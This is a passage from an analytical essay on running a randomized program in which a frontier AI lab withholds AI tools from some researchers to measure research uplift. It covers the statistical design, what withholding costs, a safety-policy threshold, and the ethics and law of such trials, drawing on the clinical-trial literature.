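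**Stratified draws.** The lab can divide its staff into groups, such as fast and slow researchers, and draw 5% from each. A simple draw of 30 people would be at least as uneven as the 18–12 split in the earlier example about a third of the time. Drawing 15 from each group prevents this. Stratifying adds little precision once the lab adjusts for past output, but it guarantees that small groups appear in every round. The lab has to define the groups before the draw and use the same groups in the analysis.

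The lab could reduce the variance in grades without withholding AI from more researchers by averaging the grades of two independent graders. The 2026 guidelines suggest a minimum reliability for graders, for example 0.70, meaning that at most 30% of the variance in grades comes from the graders. At that level, averaging two graders halves the variance they contribute and reduces the total variance by 15%.

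Contamination also makes an effect harder to detect. If withheld staff still get 40% of AI's benefit, measured on a log scale, the lab needs about 2.8 times as many withheld weeks to detect the same true uplift.

Pooling twelve rounds reduces the standard error by a factor of about 3.5 if each round's errors are independent, but it estimates the average for the year. If u rises steadily in logs from 1.5 to 2 over that year, the pooled estimate will be about 1.73, below the current value of 2.

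The true effect may also vary between rounds for reasons unrelated to better tools, such as which projects are under way. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a LessWrong post, estimates that if AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeats of METR's first trial could find that tasks take anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. If log u at the example lab varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest lasting average uplift that a year's rounds could detect would be about 1.20 instead of 1.10. Unlike a single trial, a standing program can at least measure this variation.

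**Randomization tests.** All the calculations so far assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when six people produce half the value. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objected to METR's regression on similar grounds. He preferred to report the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition. He also suggested that the trial's design might not allow a precise estimate of the speedup.

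A randomization test uses the draw itself instead of assuming a bell curve. If AI had no effect on anyone, each person's output would have been the same whichever names the computer had picked. The lab can therefore repeat the draw 10,000 times on the recorded data and count how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the real one. In the lab where AI does nothing, most of the repeated draws would leave out all six top researchers, as the real draw did, and give the same ratio of 2.0, so the test would correctly find nothing unusual.

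To test whether u is 1.5, the lab multiplies the withheld staff's output by 1.5 and runs the test again. The values of u that the test doesn't reject form a confidence interval, assuming AI multiplies everyone's output by the same factor. The repeated draws must follow the procedure used for the real assignment, including any teams, strata or excused staff. The method accounts accurately for the noise in output but doesn't reduce it. The lab can combine it with CUPED to gain precision.

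### Checking the results every month

People running a standing program will be tempted to check the results after every round. Suppose the true u is 2 and each month the lab uses all its data so far to test whether u differs from 2. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one over twelve months is about 20%. If the lab acts on the first significant result, it may tighten its safeguards or declare itself below a threshold because of chance variation.

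The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the twelve checks, so that each uses a threshold of about 0.4%. This raises the smallest uplift that a full year can detect from 1.10 to 1.13. However, the lab has to know in advance how many checks there will be, which it can't in a standing program because there is no final round.

An always-valid interval has no such limit. It has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check, however many there are. One version extends the following distance on either side of the estimated log u:

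s · √[(n + r) · ln((n + r) / (0.05² · r))] / n

Here s is the standard error of one round, n is the number of rounds so far, and r is a constant the lab fixes in advance to choose when the interval is most precise. With r at 1.5, which suits a year of monthly rounds, an estimate of 1.5 has an interval from 0.95 to 2.36 after one round. After twelve rounds, the same estimate has an interval from 1.36 to 1.66, which is about 55% wider on a log scale than the ordinary interval.

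In return, anyone can look at the results at any time and stop or continue as they like. The formula assumes roughly normal errors and a known s. The interval covers the average of log u over all rounds so far, which will lag behind the current value as the tools improve. The lab could start a new interval each year, accepting a separate 5% risk of error for each one.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

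An analyst's choices can change the estimate of u even when nobody has distorted the data. If the lab has three measures of output, two ways to treat washout days and two rules for excluding people who were ill, the analyst could produce twelve different estimates. Someone who wanted a low figure could choose the lowest and justify it afterward. Analysts acting in good faith can also disagree. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research by Aczel and colleagues in which 74% of reanalyses of social and behavioral studies reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to its numbers. The disagreement over numbers matters here because the program is meant to produce a numerical estimate.

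Under the guidelines, researchers should register their plan publicly before collecting data and report every departure from it. The plan should specify one primary outcome, the minimum detectable effect, who runs the draw, and the software and random seed they use. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, even if they broke the rule.

Many journals require registration for field experiments, but machine learning conferences do not, according to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025). The paper also calls for a power calculation beforehand, because a trial that is too small wastes participants' time. A lab that can't publish its plan could deposit a dated copy with an outside evaluator. The plan will need revising as tools and jobs change, but revisions should apply only from the next round, and the lab should report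 results under both the old and new rules for a while.

For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. This raises the 2.8 in the formula to 3.65, so the same power requires about 70% more withheld weeks. At this threshold, the example lab could detect an uplift as small as 1.51 after one round and 1.13 after twelve. The guidelines also suggest that researchers with no better information plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With σ at 0.6, that is an uplift of 1.20 to 1.27, which the lab could detect at the stricter threshold after three to six rounds.

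The stricter threshold makes most sense for the first year's result. The guidelines allow a looser one for direct replications, and later rounds that follow the same plan are close to direct replications. A strict threshold also makes the lab slower to recognize a real acceleration, which is a problem when the result is meant to serve as a warning. The lab could publish the estimate and its interval every month and save the 0.5% test for formal claims. The guidelines are new, and nobody has tested whether following them makes trials more reliable.

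## What withholding costs as the tools improve

Withholding AI tools for more weeks makes the estimate of u more precise, but researchers get less done in each of those weeks, and the loss grows as the tools improve. The loss levels off as a share of the lab's current output, but it grows without limit when measured in work that people could do without AI.

### Two measures of the same loss

Call the amount one researcher produces in a week without AI an unaided week. With AI she produces u times as much, so taking her tools away for a week costs the lab u − 1 unaided weeks. Over a year, the example lab's 360 withheld weeks cost

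360 · (u − 1) unaided weeks

This comes to 360 at u = 2 and 3,240 at u = 10.

The lab can also compare the loss with what it would have produced if everyone had kept AI. The researcher loses u − 1 out of u, which is a fraction 1 − 1/u of her usual week. If f is the share of research time withheld, then

share of output lost = f · (1 − 1/u)

At the example lab f is 1.15%. With u at 2, the lab loses 0.58% of a year's output, or about 2.1 days of a 365-day year. With u at 10, it loses 3.8 days. A researcher can lose at most her whole week's output, so the lab's loss never exceeds 4.2 days, however good the tools become. Anthropic's chief executive announced in November that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Six weeks is ten times the program's maximum loss, although a lab can go on with other research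 while pretraining is delayed.

Both measures are correct. When u rises from 2 to 10, the loss, measured in weeks of unaided work, grows ninefold, but the lab's total output grows fivefold, so the share of output lost grows only 1.8-fold. The share better measures how far the lab falls behind where it would have been.

A team's manager is more likely to feel the loss in unaided weeks. Suppose each task on her list takes one person a week without AI. At u = 2, her team of ten finishes 20 tasks in a normal week, and withholding AI from one person leaves one undone. At u = 10, the team finishes 100, and withholding leaves nine undone. The loss rises from 5% to 9% of the team's output, but the manager has nine unfinished tasks to explain instead of one.

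In the write-up of its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR warned that randomized trials might become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. The increase is clearest when a trial pays people by the hour until they finish a task. At the $50 an hour METR paid in its second developer trial, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it would cost $100 with AI and $1,000 without. The example lab avoids this problem by withholding AI for a fixed time and accepting whatever people finish.

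### Why the question matters more than the tools

The cost also depends on what the lab wants to learn. With many comparison staff, the formula for the minimum detectable effect implies that showing AI helps at all takes about

n = (2.8σ / ln u)² withheld weeks

The total loss is n · (u − 1) weeks of unaided work. When u is larger, each withheld week loses more work, but the lab needs fewer withheld weeks. The table uses a σ of 0.6 and also gives the loss for a harder task, measuring u to within 10%.

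| True u | Withheld weeks to show that AI helps | Loss in unaided weeks | Loss from measuring u to within 10%, in unaided weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 311 | 31 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 8.6 | 76 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 152 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 304 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 593 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1,368 |

The loss from showing that AI helps falls until u is near 4.9, where ln u = 2(1 − 1/u), and then slowly rises. The smallest numbers of weeks are not practical designs, since a trial of one person is unreliable, but they show that a lab with powerful tools can find out in a single round whether AI helps.

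Measuring u to within 10% takes about 152 withheld weeks, or five rounds. The 95% margin on log u is 1.96σ/√n, and setting it equal to ln 1.1 gives n = 152. That equation doesn't include u, so better tools don't reduce the number of weeks needed, and the loss grows in proportion to u − 1. The loss is still small as a share of output, equivalent to 0.9 days of output when u is 2 and 1.6 days when u is 10.

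Those five rounds take five months, during which u may change. A lab that wanted a new estimate of this quality every quarter would need 608 withheld weeks a year, well above the example lab's 360. A lab withholding that much would lose 6.4 days at u = 10.

### Costs outside the formulas

Both formulas include only the withheld researcher's own output, but her teammates may have to wait for her. If each of the other nine loses 2% of a week, their combined 18% adds to the 50% she loses herself at u = 2, and the program's annual loss rises from 2.1 days to 2.9. The waits also grow with u, because a piece of code that takes her one day with AI takes two days without it at u = 2 and five days at u = 5.

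Withholding may also waste computing power. In Greenblatt's rough formula, researchers' output has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. A 0.58% fall in researchers' output would then slow the lab's progress by only 0.32%, or 1.2 days a year, provided the cluster stays busy. If staff without the tools leave idle the chips they would otherwise have used, the lab also loses 0.58% of its compute, and the delay is again 2.1 days. Reserving a share of the cluster for these staff keeps the comparison fair but makes idle chips more likely. The lab could use the idle chips for low-priority jobs that don't count toward anyone's measured output.

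Deadlines can make the loss much larger than the average. Suppose the whole lab is always waiting for one person to finish something. She has a 5% chance of losing AI in each round, and at u = 2 a withheld week puts her half a week behind. Over twelve rounds the expected delay is 2.1 days, the same as in the formula. But if six people at any time each have work that could hold up everyone else, at least one of them would lose AI in about three rounds a year, and the lab would lose about 11 days. This is an extreme case, because colleagues could take over some of the work. Still, the risk of such delays is a good reason to let people declare a few weeks in which they can't take part.

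Some people might resign. If the lab loses 20 weeks of AI-assisted work each time it has to find and train a replacement, nine departures a year (1.5% of the example lab's staff) would add up to 180 lost weeks, as many as the program loses directly at u = 2. No known trial shows whether a program like this would drive away that many people, or any.

Measuring the output takes time too. If two reviewers each spent an hour on every researcher's work after every round, grading would use 360 AI-assisted weeks a year, twice the time lost directly to withholding at u = 2. The lab could instead grade the 30 staff without AI tools and a random 60 of the others. That would take 54 weeks a year and make the margin of error only 19% wider.

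### How much people value the tools

METR's 2026 survey gives a rough idea of which u to use in the cost formulas. Respondents reported median gains of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. METR asked about value in three ways: how long people would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, what fraction of the value they would have produced without it, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire.

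The choice between speed and value makes a large difference. With u at 3, the example lab loses 2.8 days a year to the program, or 720 unaided weeks. With u at 1.4, it loses 1.2 days, or 144 unaided weeks.

Value is the better measure of what a lab loses by withholding AI, as one of METR's examples shows. A researcher spends a tenth of her week on a website that would take 30 times as long to build by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of her work. Her speed-up is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, which implies she would lose 74% of her output without AI. In practice she would skip the website and spend those hours on something else, so the lab would lose very little.

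Respondents also expect the gain in value to grow. On one wording of the question, the median respondent put it at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If those figures applied to the example lab, the days lost to the program each year would rise from 1.0 to 2.1 and then to 2.5. They may not apply, since the respondents were not a random sample of researchers. More than a third were academics or PhD students, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR also notes that surveys have tended to report larger gains than field experiments, though most of the experiments tested older tools.

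The 29% of a month's salary that the median respondent would give up to keep AI also implies a value of u. If someone's pay were proportional to her output, AI would be worth 1 − 1/u of her pay, so 29% corresponds to a u of 1.4. That is close to the lowest of the value estimates, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Most people's pay doesn't depend on one month's output, and their employer captures most of what AI adds. METR also used Claude to estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents named sums larger than their estimated pay. METR suggested instead asking employers what they would accept to give up AI.

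The 29% still gives a first guess at what compensation might cost. Paying staff an extra 29% of their salary for each week they go without the tools would cost the example lab 104 weeks' pay a year, or about 0.3% of its research payroll. About half of the staff would presumably want more than 29%.

In METR's second trial, some developers turned down real money to avoid working without AI, which is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. One who did take part compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. But METR didn't vary the pay systematically, so the trial can't show how much pay would have been enough.

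### What the cheaper versions lose

The table compares the full program with four versions that lose less output. It assumes that the newest model always gives 1.2 times the output of the one before it.

| Version | Days of output lost a year at u = 2 | At u = 10 | Margin of error on the year's average u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people a month for a week | 2.1 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 15 people a month for a week | 1.1 | 1.9 | 9% |
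| 30 people a month for one day | 0.4 | 0.8 | 15% |
| All AI withheld in two rounds, only the newest model in ten | 0.9 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Only the newest model withheld in all twelve rounds | 0.7 | 0.7 | No estimate of u |

Halving the number of people in the program is the least damaging way to save. It halves the cost and raises the margin of error from 7% to 9%, but the monthly figures become noisier and small groups of staff appear less often.

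One-day rounds reduce the amount of lost work further, but they introduce bias. The 15% margin assumes that a person's good and bad days are independent, and it excludes the error from people filling the day with meetings and putting off their coding until the next. Splitting the same 360 weeks into shorter rounds would not reduce the lost work, which depends on the total time withheld.

If a lab withholds only the newest model, the loss depends on the gain from that one release and not on u, so it would stay at 0.7 days even if u reached 100. But detecting a gain of 1.2 takes about 85 withheld weeks, or three rounds, which is more than a lab with monthly releases could devote to each model.

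Assigned tasks like the one in METR's November pilot interrupt ordinary work only briefly. If 60 researchers each spent eight hours on such a task, they would use 12 person-weeks of AI-assisted time. Unless the lab needed the task done anyway, all of that time is lost, including the time of researchers who had the better model.

Surveys require no withholding. Chan and colleagues list them among the most straightforward metrics for a company and say that trials comparing people with and without AI need "significantly more effort". But a half-hour questionnaire for all 600 researchers every month would take 90 AI-assisted weeks a year, half the program's direct cost at u = 2. Surveying 100 researchers each month would take 15 weeks a year, and for most purposes the lab would learn nearly as much.

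### One decision that a better estimate could change

Estimating u is worthwhile only if some possible result would change what the lab does. An estimate could matter, for example, to the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Once AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, or Anthropic expects it to, the company plans to complete ambitious security projects and to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish Risk Reports on this work for outside review.

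The policy states that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, a point Anthropic clarified in April 2026 after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous. A lab therefore has to convert u into a rate of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, the rate doubles when u reaches about 3.5. In July, Kwa of METR guessed that this could happen within a year or so.

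Existing evidence does not establish when Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document dated November 9 said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

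A withholding round would now come too late to inform that declaration. It could have helped in August, when Anthropic put its speed-up just below two, a judgment that METR questioned in its November review. A series of rounds would also have given Anthropic a measured trend to base its expectations on. METR (2026) had criticized the February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and u measures that kind of acceleration directly.

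Suppose the example lab adopts the same threshold. Its best guess is that u is 2.5, with a 95% range from 1.25 to 5, so there is about one chance in six that u is above 3.5. The extra safeguards would cost 10 days of output a year. The lab judges that going without them after crossing the threshold would be as bad as losing 100 days. (These figures are invented, and the last would be very hard to agree on.)

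Without better information, the lab should adopt the safeguards, because a one-in-six chance of losing 100 days is worse than a certain loss of 10. If it knew u exactly, it would adopt them only when needed and lose an average of 1.7 days, saving 8.3. An estimate of u with a 10% margin would save about 7.6 days, but would require 152 withheld weeks, which would mean losing 1.1 days at u = 2.5.

The estimate of u is less useful if the lab is unsure of Greenblatt's exponent. The rate of progress doubles when u is 2.9 if the exponent is 0.65, but only when u is 4.7 if it is 0.45. If the lab thinks the exponent could be anywhere in that range, the same estimate of u saves it about 6 days. More rounds would not help much, because they can't measure the exponent. The estimate would be even less useful if it were biased by colleagues' AI use or by staff being out of practice.

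The answer also depends on how much time the safeguards take up. If they take up one day a year instead of ten, even perfect information would save only 0.8 days, less than the time lost to the 152 withheld weeks. The lab should then adopt the safeguards without waiting for a measurement.

The lab needs precision only when u is close to the threshold. If the true u is 2.5, about 25 withheld weeks would give the lab an 80% chance of showing that u is below 3.5. If u is 3.0, it would need about 119 withheld weeks, and if u is 3.3, about 815, which would take the program more than two years to collect. By then u would almost certainly have changed, so a lab this close to the threshold would do better to act as if it had already crossed it.

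## Consent, fairness and the analogy with clinical trials

The example lab loses a few days of output a year to the program, but each round burdens 30 people who did not choose it. Medical researchers have argued for decades about when they may randomly assign people to go without something useful. Much of that argument concerns equipoise, real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better.

### Whose uncertainty counts

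Under the original version of equipoise, which *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) credits to Charles Fried, a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial only if she is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. Few doctors could stay that uncertain for long. Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) points out that the evidence that makes a trial worth running usually favors the new treatment already. Each result then shifts the balance of evidence further, and the first pair of patients counts as much as the last. The paper cites a breast cancer trial that ended for lack of patients, largely because the investigators were not in equipoise.

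Freedman thinks hiding the results from the doctors until the trial ends doesn't solve the problem. A doctor has a duty to find out anything relevant to her patient's treatment, so agreeing not to see the results would be like declining to call the laboratory for a test result.

Freedman instead proposed "clinical equipoise", under which a trial is acceptable if experts disagree about which treatment is better and the trial could reasonably be expected to settle the dispute. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may still enroll her patients, provided she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the other.

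Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, object that clinical equipoise merges two principles. One is that a trial needs an honest null hypothesis, meaning that it asks a worthwhile question whose answer nobody knows. The other is that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A placebo-controlled trial of a new antidepressant, for example, can satisfy the first and break the second, because researchers may not know whether the new drug beats a placebo but do know that existing drugs do.

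Miller and Brody accept the first principle and reject the second as a general rule. They argue that doctors owe each patient the best care, whereas research aims at knowledge and needs its own ethics. In their view, researchers may impose a burden that doesn't benefit the participant if the burden is not excessive and the knowledge justifies it. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they had already called for abandoning clinical equipoise.

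### How belief hardened in the ECMO trials

A series of trials in newborns shows what can happen when researchers randomize patients after deciding which treatment is better. In the early 1980s, about 80% of babies with a severe lung condition called persistent pulmonary hypertension died. Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan began treating them with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and about 80% survived. According to Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, the team was already convinced that ECMO worked but believed other doctors would accept only a randomized trial.

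*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) used a "play-the-winner" rule to limit the number of babies who went without ECMO. Treatments were assigned as if by drawing balls from an urn that began with one ball for each treatment. After each baby, the researchers added a ball for the treatment given if the baby lived, or for the other treatment if the baby died. The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. Every later baby got ECMO and survived, so by the tenth draw the chance of conventional treatment had fallen to 1 in 11. Including two babies treated after the planned ten, all eleven who got ECMO survived, and the one who got conventional treatment died.

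Many statisticians were unpersuaded by a control group of one, especially since that baby had been the sickest in the trial. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a second trial, at two Boston hospitals, that used ordinary randomization until four babies had died in either group. The limit of four was a compromise. If ECMO raised survival from 20% to 80%, the trial would have a 55% chance of detecting the improvement with a limit of three deaths, 77% with four and 84% with five. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and all nine on ECMO lived. The hospitals then gave ECMO to the next 20 babies, and 19 survived.

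Critics still considered the randomized part too small, so British researchers ran a third trial, which covered a wider range of breathing failures. It ended early, after 185 babies, because too many were dying on conventional treatment. The play-the-winner rule had protected babies in the first trial, but it left so little evidence that more babies went without ECMO in the next two. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes the controversy as a main reason researchers rarely used such rules for the following 20 years.

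The same rule would ruin a withholding program. Each time researchers with AI did better than those without it, the lab would withhold it from fewer people, but the number of withheld weeks needed to measure u to within 10% doesn't fall as the tools improve.

Bartlett's confidence was justified, but confidence is generally a poor guide to whether something works. Worrall cites a 1977 review of trials in surgery and anesthesia, in which only 49% of new treatments proved better than the standard ones. Economists and machine learning specialists were just as confident that AI would speed up the developers in METR's first trial, and it slowed them down.

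### Trials that withdraw a working drug

Randomized withdrawal trials are a closer parallel than the ECMO trials, because researchers at a frontier lab already have AI, while the babies had not been receiving ECMO before they were randomized. In a withdrawal trial, every patient first takes the drug, and those who improve are then randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. Investigators compare how many in each group relapse, and a patient who relapses can usually go back on the drug at once.

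With that safeguard, a drug trial loses little information, because relapse is the outcome it measures, but a lab would lose more. If a researcher gets her agents back on Wednesday because her project is failing, the lab can't observe what she would have produced without them by Friday, and the missing data would come from exactly the weeks when AI matters most.

Drug withdrawal trials and the withholding of AI tools also share the problem of dependence. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause symptoms that look like a relapse, which makes the drug seem more effective than it is. Doctors can reduce the dose gradually to avoid this. The lab's nearest equivalent is washout days.

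People object more to losing a treatment than to not getting a new one. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, reports that patients with few options may accept randomization for a chance at a new drug, but are more likely to see randomization as a loss of care when established treatments exist.

Miller and Brody describe medical studies that go further and deliberately bring back symptoms in people who have recovered from depression, typically for several hours and for two days at most. They consider such studies controversial but justifiable if the science is sound, an ethics board approves, researchers monitor participants closely and everyone gives informed consent. A week without coding agents is a much milder burden, but compulsory random assignment would not meet the requirement for informed consent.

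### Where the analogy breaks down

A withholding round fails Freedman's test because, although experts disagree about how much AI speeds up research at a frontier lab, hardly any would now recommend working without it. The round does satisfy the honest null hypothesis principle, because whether u is above or below 3.5 is an open question and the answer could change which safeguards a lab adopts. Miller and Brody's approach therefore fits the program better. Under that approach, the case for withholding depends on the size of the burden and the value of the estimate.

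Equipoise also rests on a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available treatment, and employers have no matching duty to give each employee the best available tools. Companies take away software, move people to slower projects and cut their computing budgets without asking them. But employers do owe their staff fair treatment, and withholding AI tools could be unfair.

A researcher who loses AI produces less and may lose standing. Losing it for one week reduces her output over a 13-week quarter by about 4% at u = 2 and about 7% at u = 10. The average loss is small, but a rival team may publish first, or a colleague may finish an experiment she would have been credited for. Chance also spreads the burden unevenly within a year. With 12 independent draws at 5% each, about 12 of the 600 researchers would lose AI three or more times. Excusing people for three rounds after each round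 in which they lose AI would limit anyone to three.

A patient in a control group bears most of the harm of going without treatment. When a lab withholds AI tools from a researcher, some of the harm may fall on outsiders, depending on what the researcher works on. If slower capabilities research delays a product, the company loses revenue, but the public may lose nothing and might even gain time to prepare, though people who expect large benefits from faster AI would disagree. A week's delay to a method for detecting deception in models could leave the public less safe.

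Suppose 120 of the example lab's researchers work on safety. Drawing them at the same rate as everyone else would withhold AI from them for 72 person-weeks a year, which at u = 2 means losing 36 person-weeks of AI-assisted safety work. Exempting them would hardly matter for a threshold that concerns capabilities progress, but the lab would then never learn whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, which outsiders have good reason to ask. The lab could instead draw safety researchers at half the usual rate and give each of them double weight in the lab-wide average. This would withhold AI from them for 36 person-weeks a year, enough to detect an uplift of about 1.3 among them.

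### Whether an employee can refuse

Freedman discusses two proposals for running trials without equipoise. Paul Meier thought that most people would give up a modest expected gain so that everyone could learn something valuable. Don Marquis suggested that only an ethics permitting conscription could justify existing practice. Freedman rejected both, partly because very ill patients may not feel altruistic and partly because being able to conscript people doesn't make it right. Meier's argument suits lab staff better than dying patients, since staff have far less at stake and many care about the answer, but choosing them by a random draw they can't refuse is still a mild form of conscription.

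A formal right to refuse may not change much, because an employee is not free to say no if she expects her manager to find out and remember it at promotion time. The lab can hide refusals fairly easily if someone outside the management chain runs the draw and contacts the 30 people privately. Anyone who declines keeps her tools, so to her colleagues she looks like the hundreds who were never drawn.

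Asking only those 30 for consent has a medical precedent. In the Michigan trial, the doctors sought consent from parents whose babies had drawn ECMO, but not from the parents of the baby who drew conventional treatment, to spare them a frightening conversation about surgery that would not happen. A lab would do the reverse and ask the people who stand to lose something. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports that most of the public accepted asking for consent after the draw, though the survey was about a trial of a common food supplement.

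### What the law requires

In the United States, the Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on research with people, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and institutions that have agreed to apply the rules more widely. A company that pays for a study of its own staff usually falls outside these rules and doesn't need an ethics board's approval. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal rules to all research on people, whoever pays for it. If a university joined the program, its ethics board would probably review it, and could waive consent if the risk was minimal and the study would be impractical without the waiver.

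Even where the rules apply, a company might call the program "quality improvement". Hospitals often classify tests of their own procedures this way, which exempts the tests from the federal requirements for review and consent (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019, *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*). *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* adds that randomization alone may not turn an evaluation into research. The quality improvement label is harder to defend for a program meant to inform governments and the public.

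US employment law mostly leaves the choice of tools to the employer, but disability law could require a lab to let a researcher keep an AI agent if she relies on it because a hand injury makes typing code uncomfortable. Labor law protects employees who object together, and a lab with a union might have to bargain over the program. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees rights over the personal data their employer collects.

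European law is stricter about the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and regulators doubt that employees usually can, because their employer has power over them. This makes consent a weak legal basis for collecting the records, though asking for it may still be the decent thing to do. A lab would more likely have to argue that it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It would have to tell staff what it records and why, consider their objections, and probably assess the risks in writing beforehand. The United Kingdom has kept similar data protection rules. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, also has a say over technology that can monitor their performance.

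### What the records reveal

To enforce the ban and measure output, the lab would log AI use, hours, code and experiments. The logs could also show who relies most on AI, who works at night and who tried to get around the ban. If the lab reads messages to look for favors between colleagues, it may come across health problems or complaints about managers.

One week without AI is too short to judge how well an individual researcher works without it, though managers may be tempted to use a round that way. Suppose the lab knew a researcher's usual output exactly, and she produced half of it in her week without AI. If the standard deviation of her weekly log output is 0.6, her own u could be from about 0.6 to 6.5. The analyst should therefore work with coded identities, managers should see only group results, and the lab should delete the individual records after the analysis.

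Performance reviews also need a firm rule, and the simplest is to exclude the withheld week and postpone any deadline that fell in or soon after it. For bonuses tied to milestones, the lab could allow the extra days implied by the latest estimate of u, which is half a week at u = 2. If the lab checks whether people are slacking, it should look at hours across the whole group and not penalize anyone for an unproductive week.

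### What a right to opt out does to the estimate

Suppose 400 of the example lab's researchers are moderate AI users, who each produce 9 units a week with AI and 6 without. The other 200 are heavy users, who each produce 12 with it and 3 without. The lab produces 6,000 units a week with AI and 3,000 without, so the true u is 2. The lab then lets people opt out before the draw.

| Who opts out | Moderate users left | Heavy users left | Estimated u |
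|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 200 | 2.00 |
| A tenth of moderate users and 60% of heavy users | 360 | 80 | 1.75 |
| A tenth of moderate users and all heavy users | 360 | 0 | 1.50 |

In the middle row, 160 people have opted out. The lab could correct the estimate by giving more weight to the 80 remaining heavy users, which would bring it back to 2 if they resemble the 120 who left. But the two groups may differ, because METR's trials suggest that people who dread working without AI would lose the most without it.

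The lab can at least show how much the refusals matter. It knows that those 160 people produce 1,800 units a week with AI, but not what they would produce without it. The figure for the whole lab would be 1.4 if their u were as low as 1, and 2.3 if it were as high as 10. The lab could publish that range beside its main estimate.

Even one refusal a year would let most researchers avoid the program, since few are drawn more than once a year. A right to postpone would distort the sample less. Someone drawn in a bad month could put off her week until the next round, which keeps her in the sample and loses only some of the busiest weeks. The lab would still need to let people with a serious objection leave the program entirely, and it should publish how many do.

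### Do people dislike the experiment or the policy?

Staff may object to being randomly assigned as well as to losing their tools. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies in which 5,873 people judged imaginary decisions either to adopt one of two policies for everyone or to compare the two in a randomized experiment. In one case, a company wanted to encourage its employees to save for retirement. About 19% of people objected to each policy, but 37% objected to the experiment. Across four experiments where the researchers coded written comments, 18% of people who read about a randomized test complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about the same organization imposing a policy on everyone.

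Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such results can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. The retirement figures fit this explanation. If objections to the two policies were independent, 35% of people would object to at least one, nearly as many as objected to the test.

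Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues used new data to estimate how people's ratings of the two policies were correlated. Based on that estimate, people rated the experiments (3.48 out of 5) about the same as their less preferred policy (3.44). The researchers' own study, *Critical condition*, likewise found that an experiment is at least as acceptable as the worst policy in it.

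In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), Meyer's group then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. The experiment scored below people's own less preferred policy in four of five cases. In the retirement case it averaged 3.36, against 3.77 for the less preferred policy, and 26% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This directly answers the dessert objection. However, 34% ranked the experiment as the best of the three.

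Later attempts have not settled the dispute. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports on a team that reproduced the original effect once, but not in six altered versions, and concluded that there was no general aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the altered versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect had disappeared.

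People's choices may also differ from what they call moral. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to help low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% considered an experiment the most moral option, but 72% chose it when their decision could determine what happened to 200 real households. Of 75 policy-makers and practitioners, 67% also chose it. But they were choosing for other people and could earn money from what the experiment revealed.

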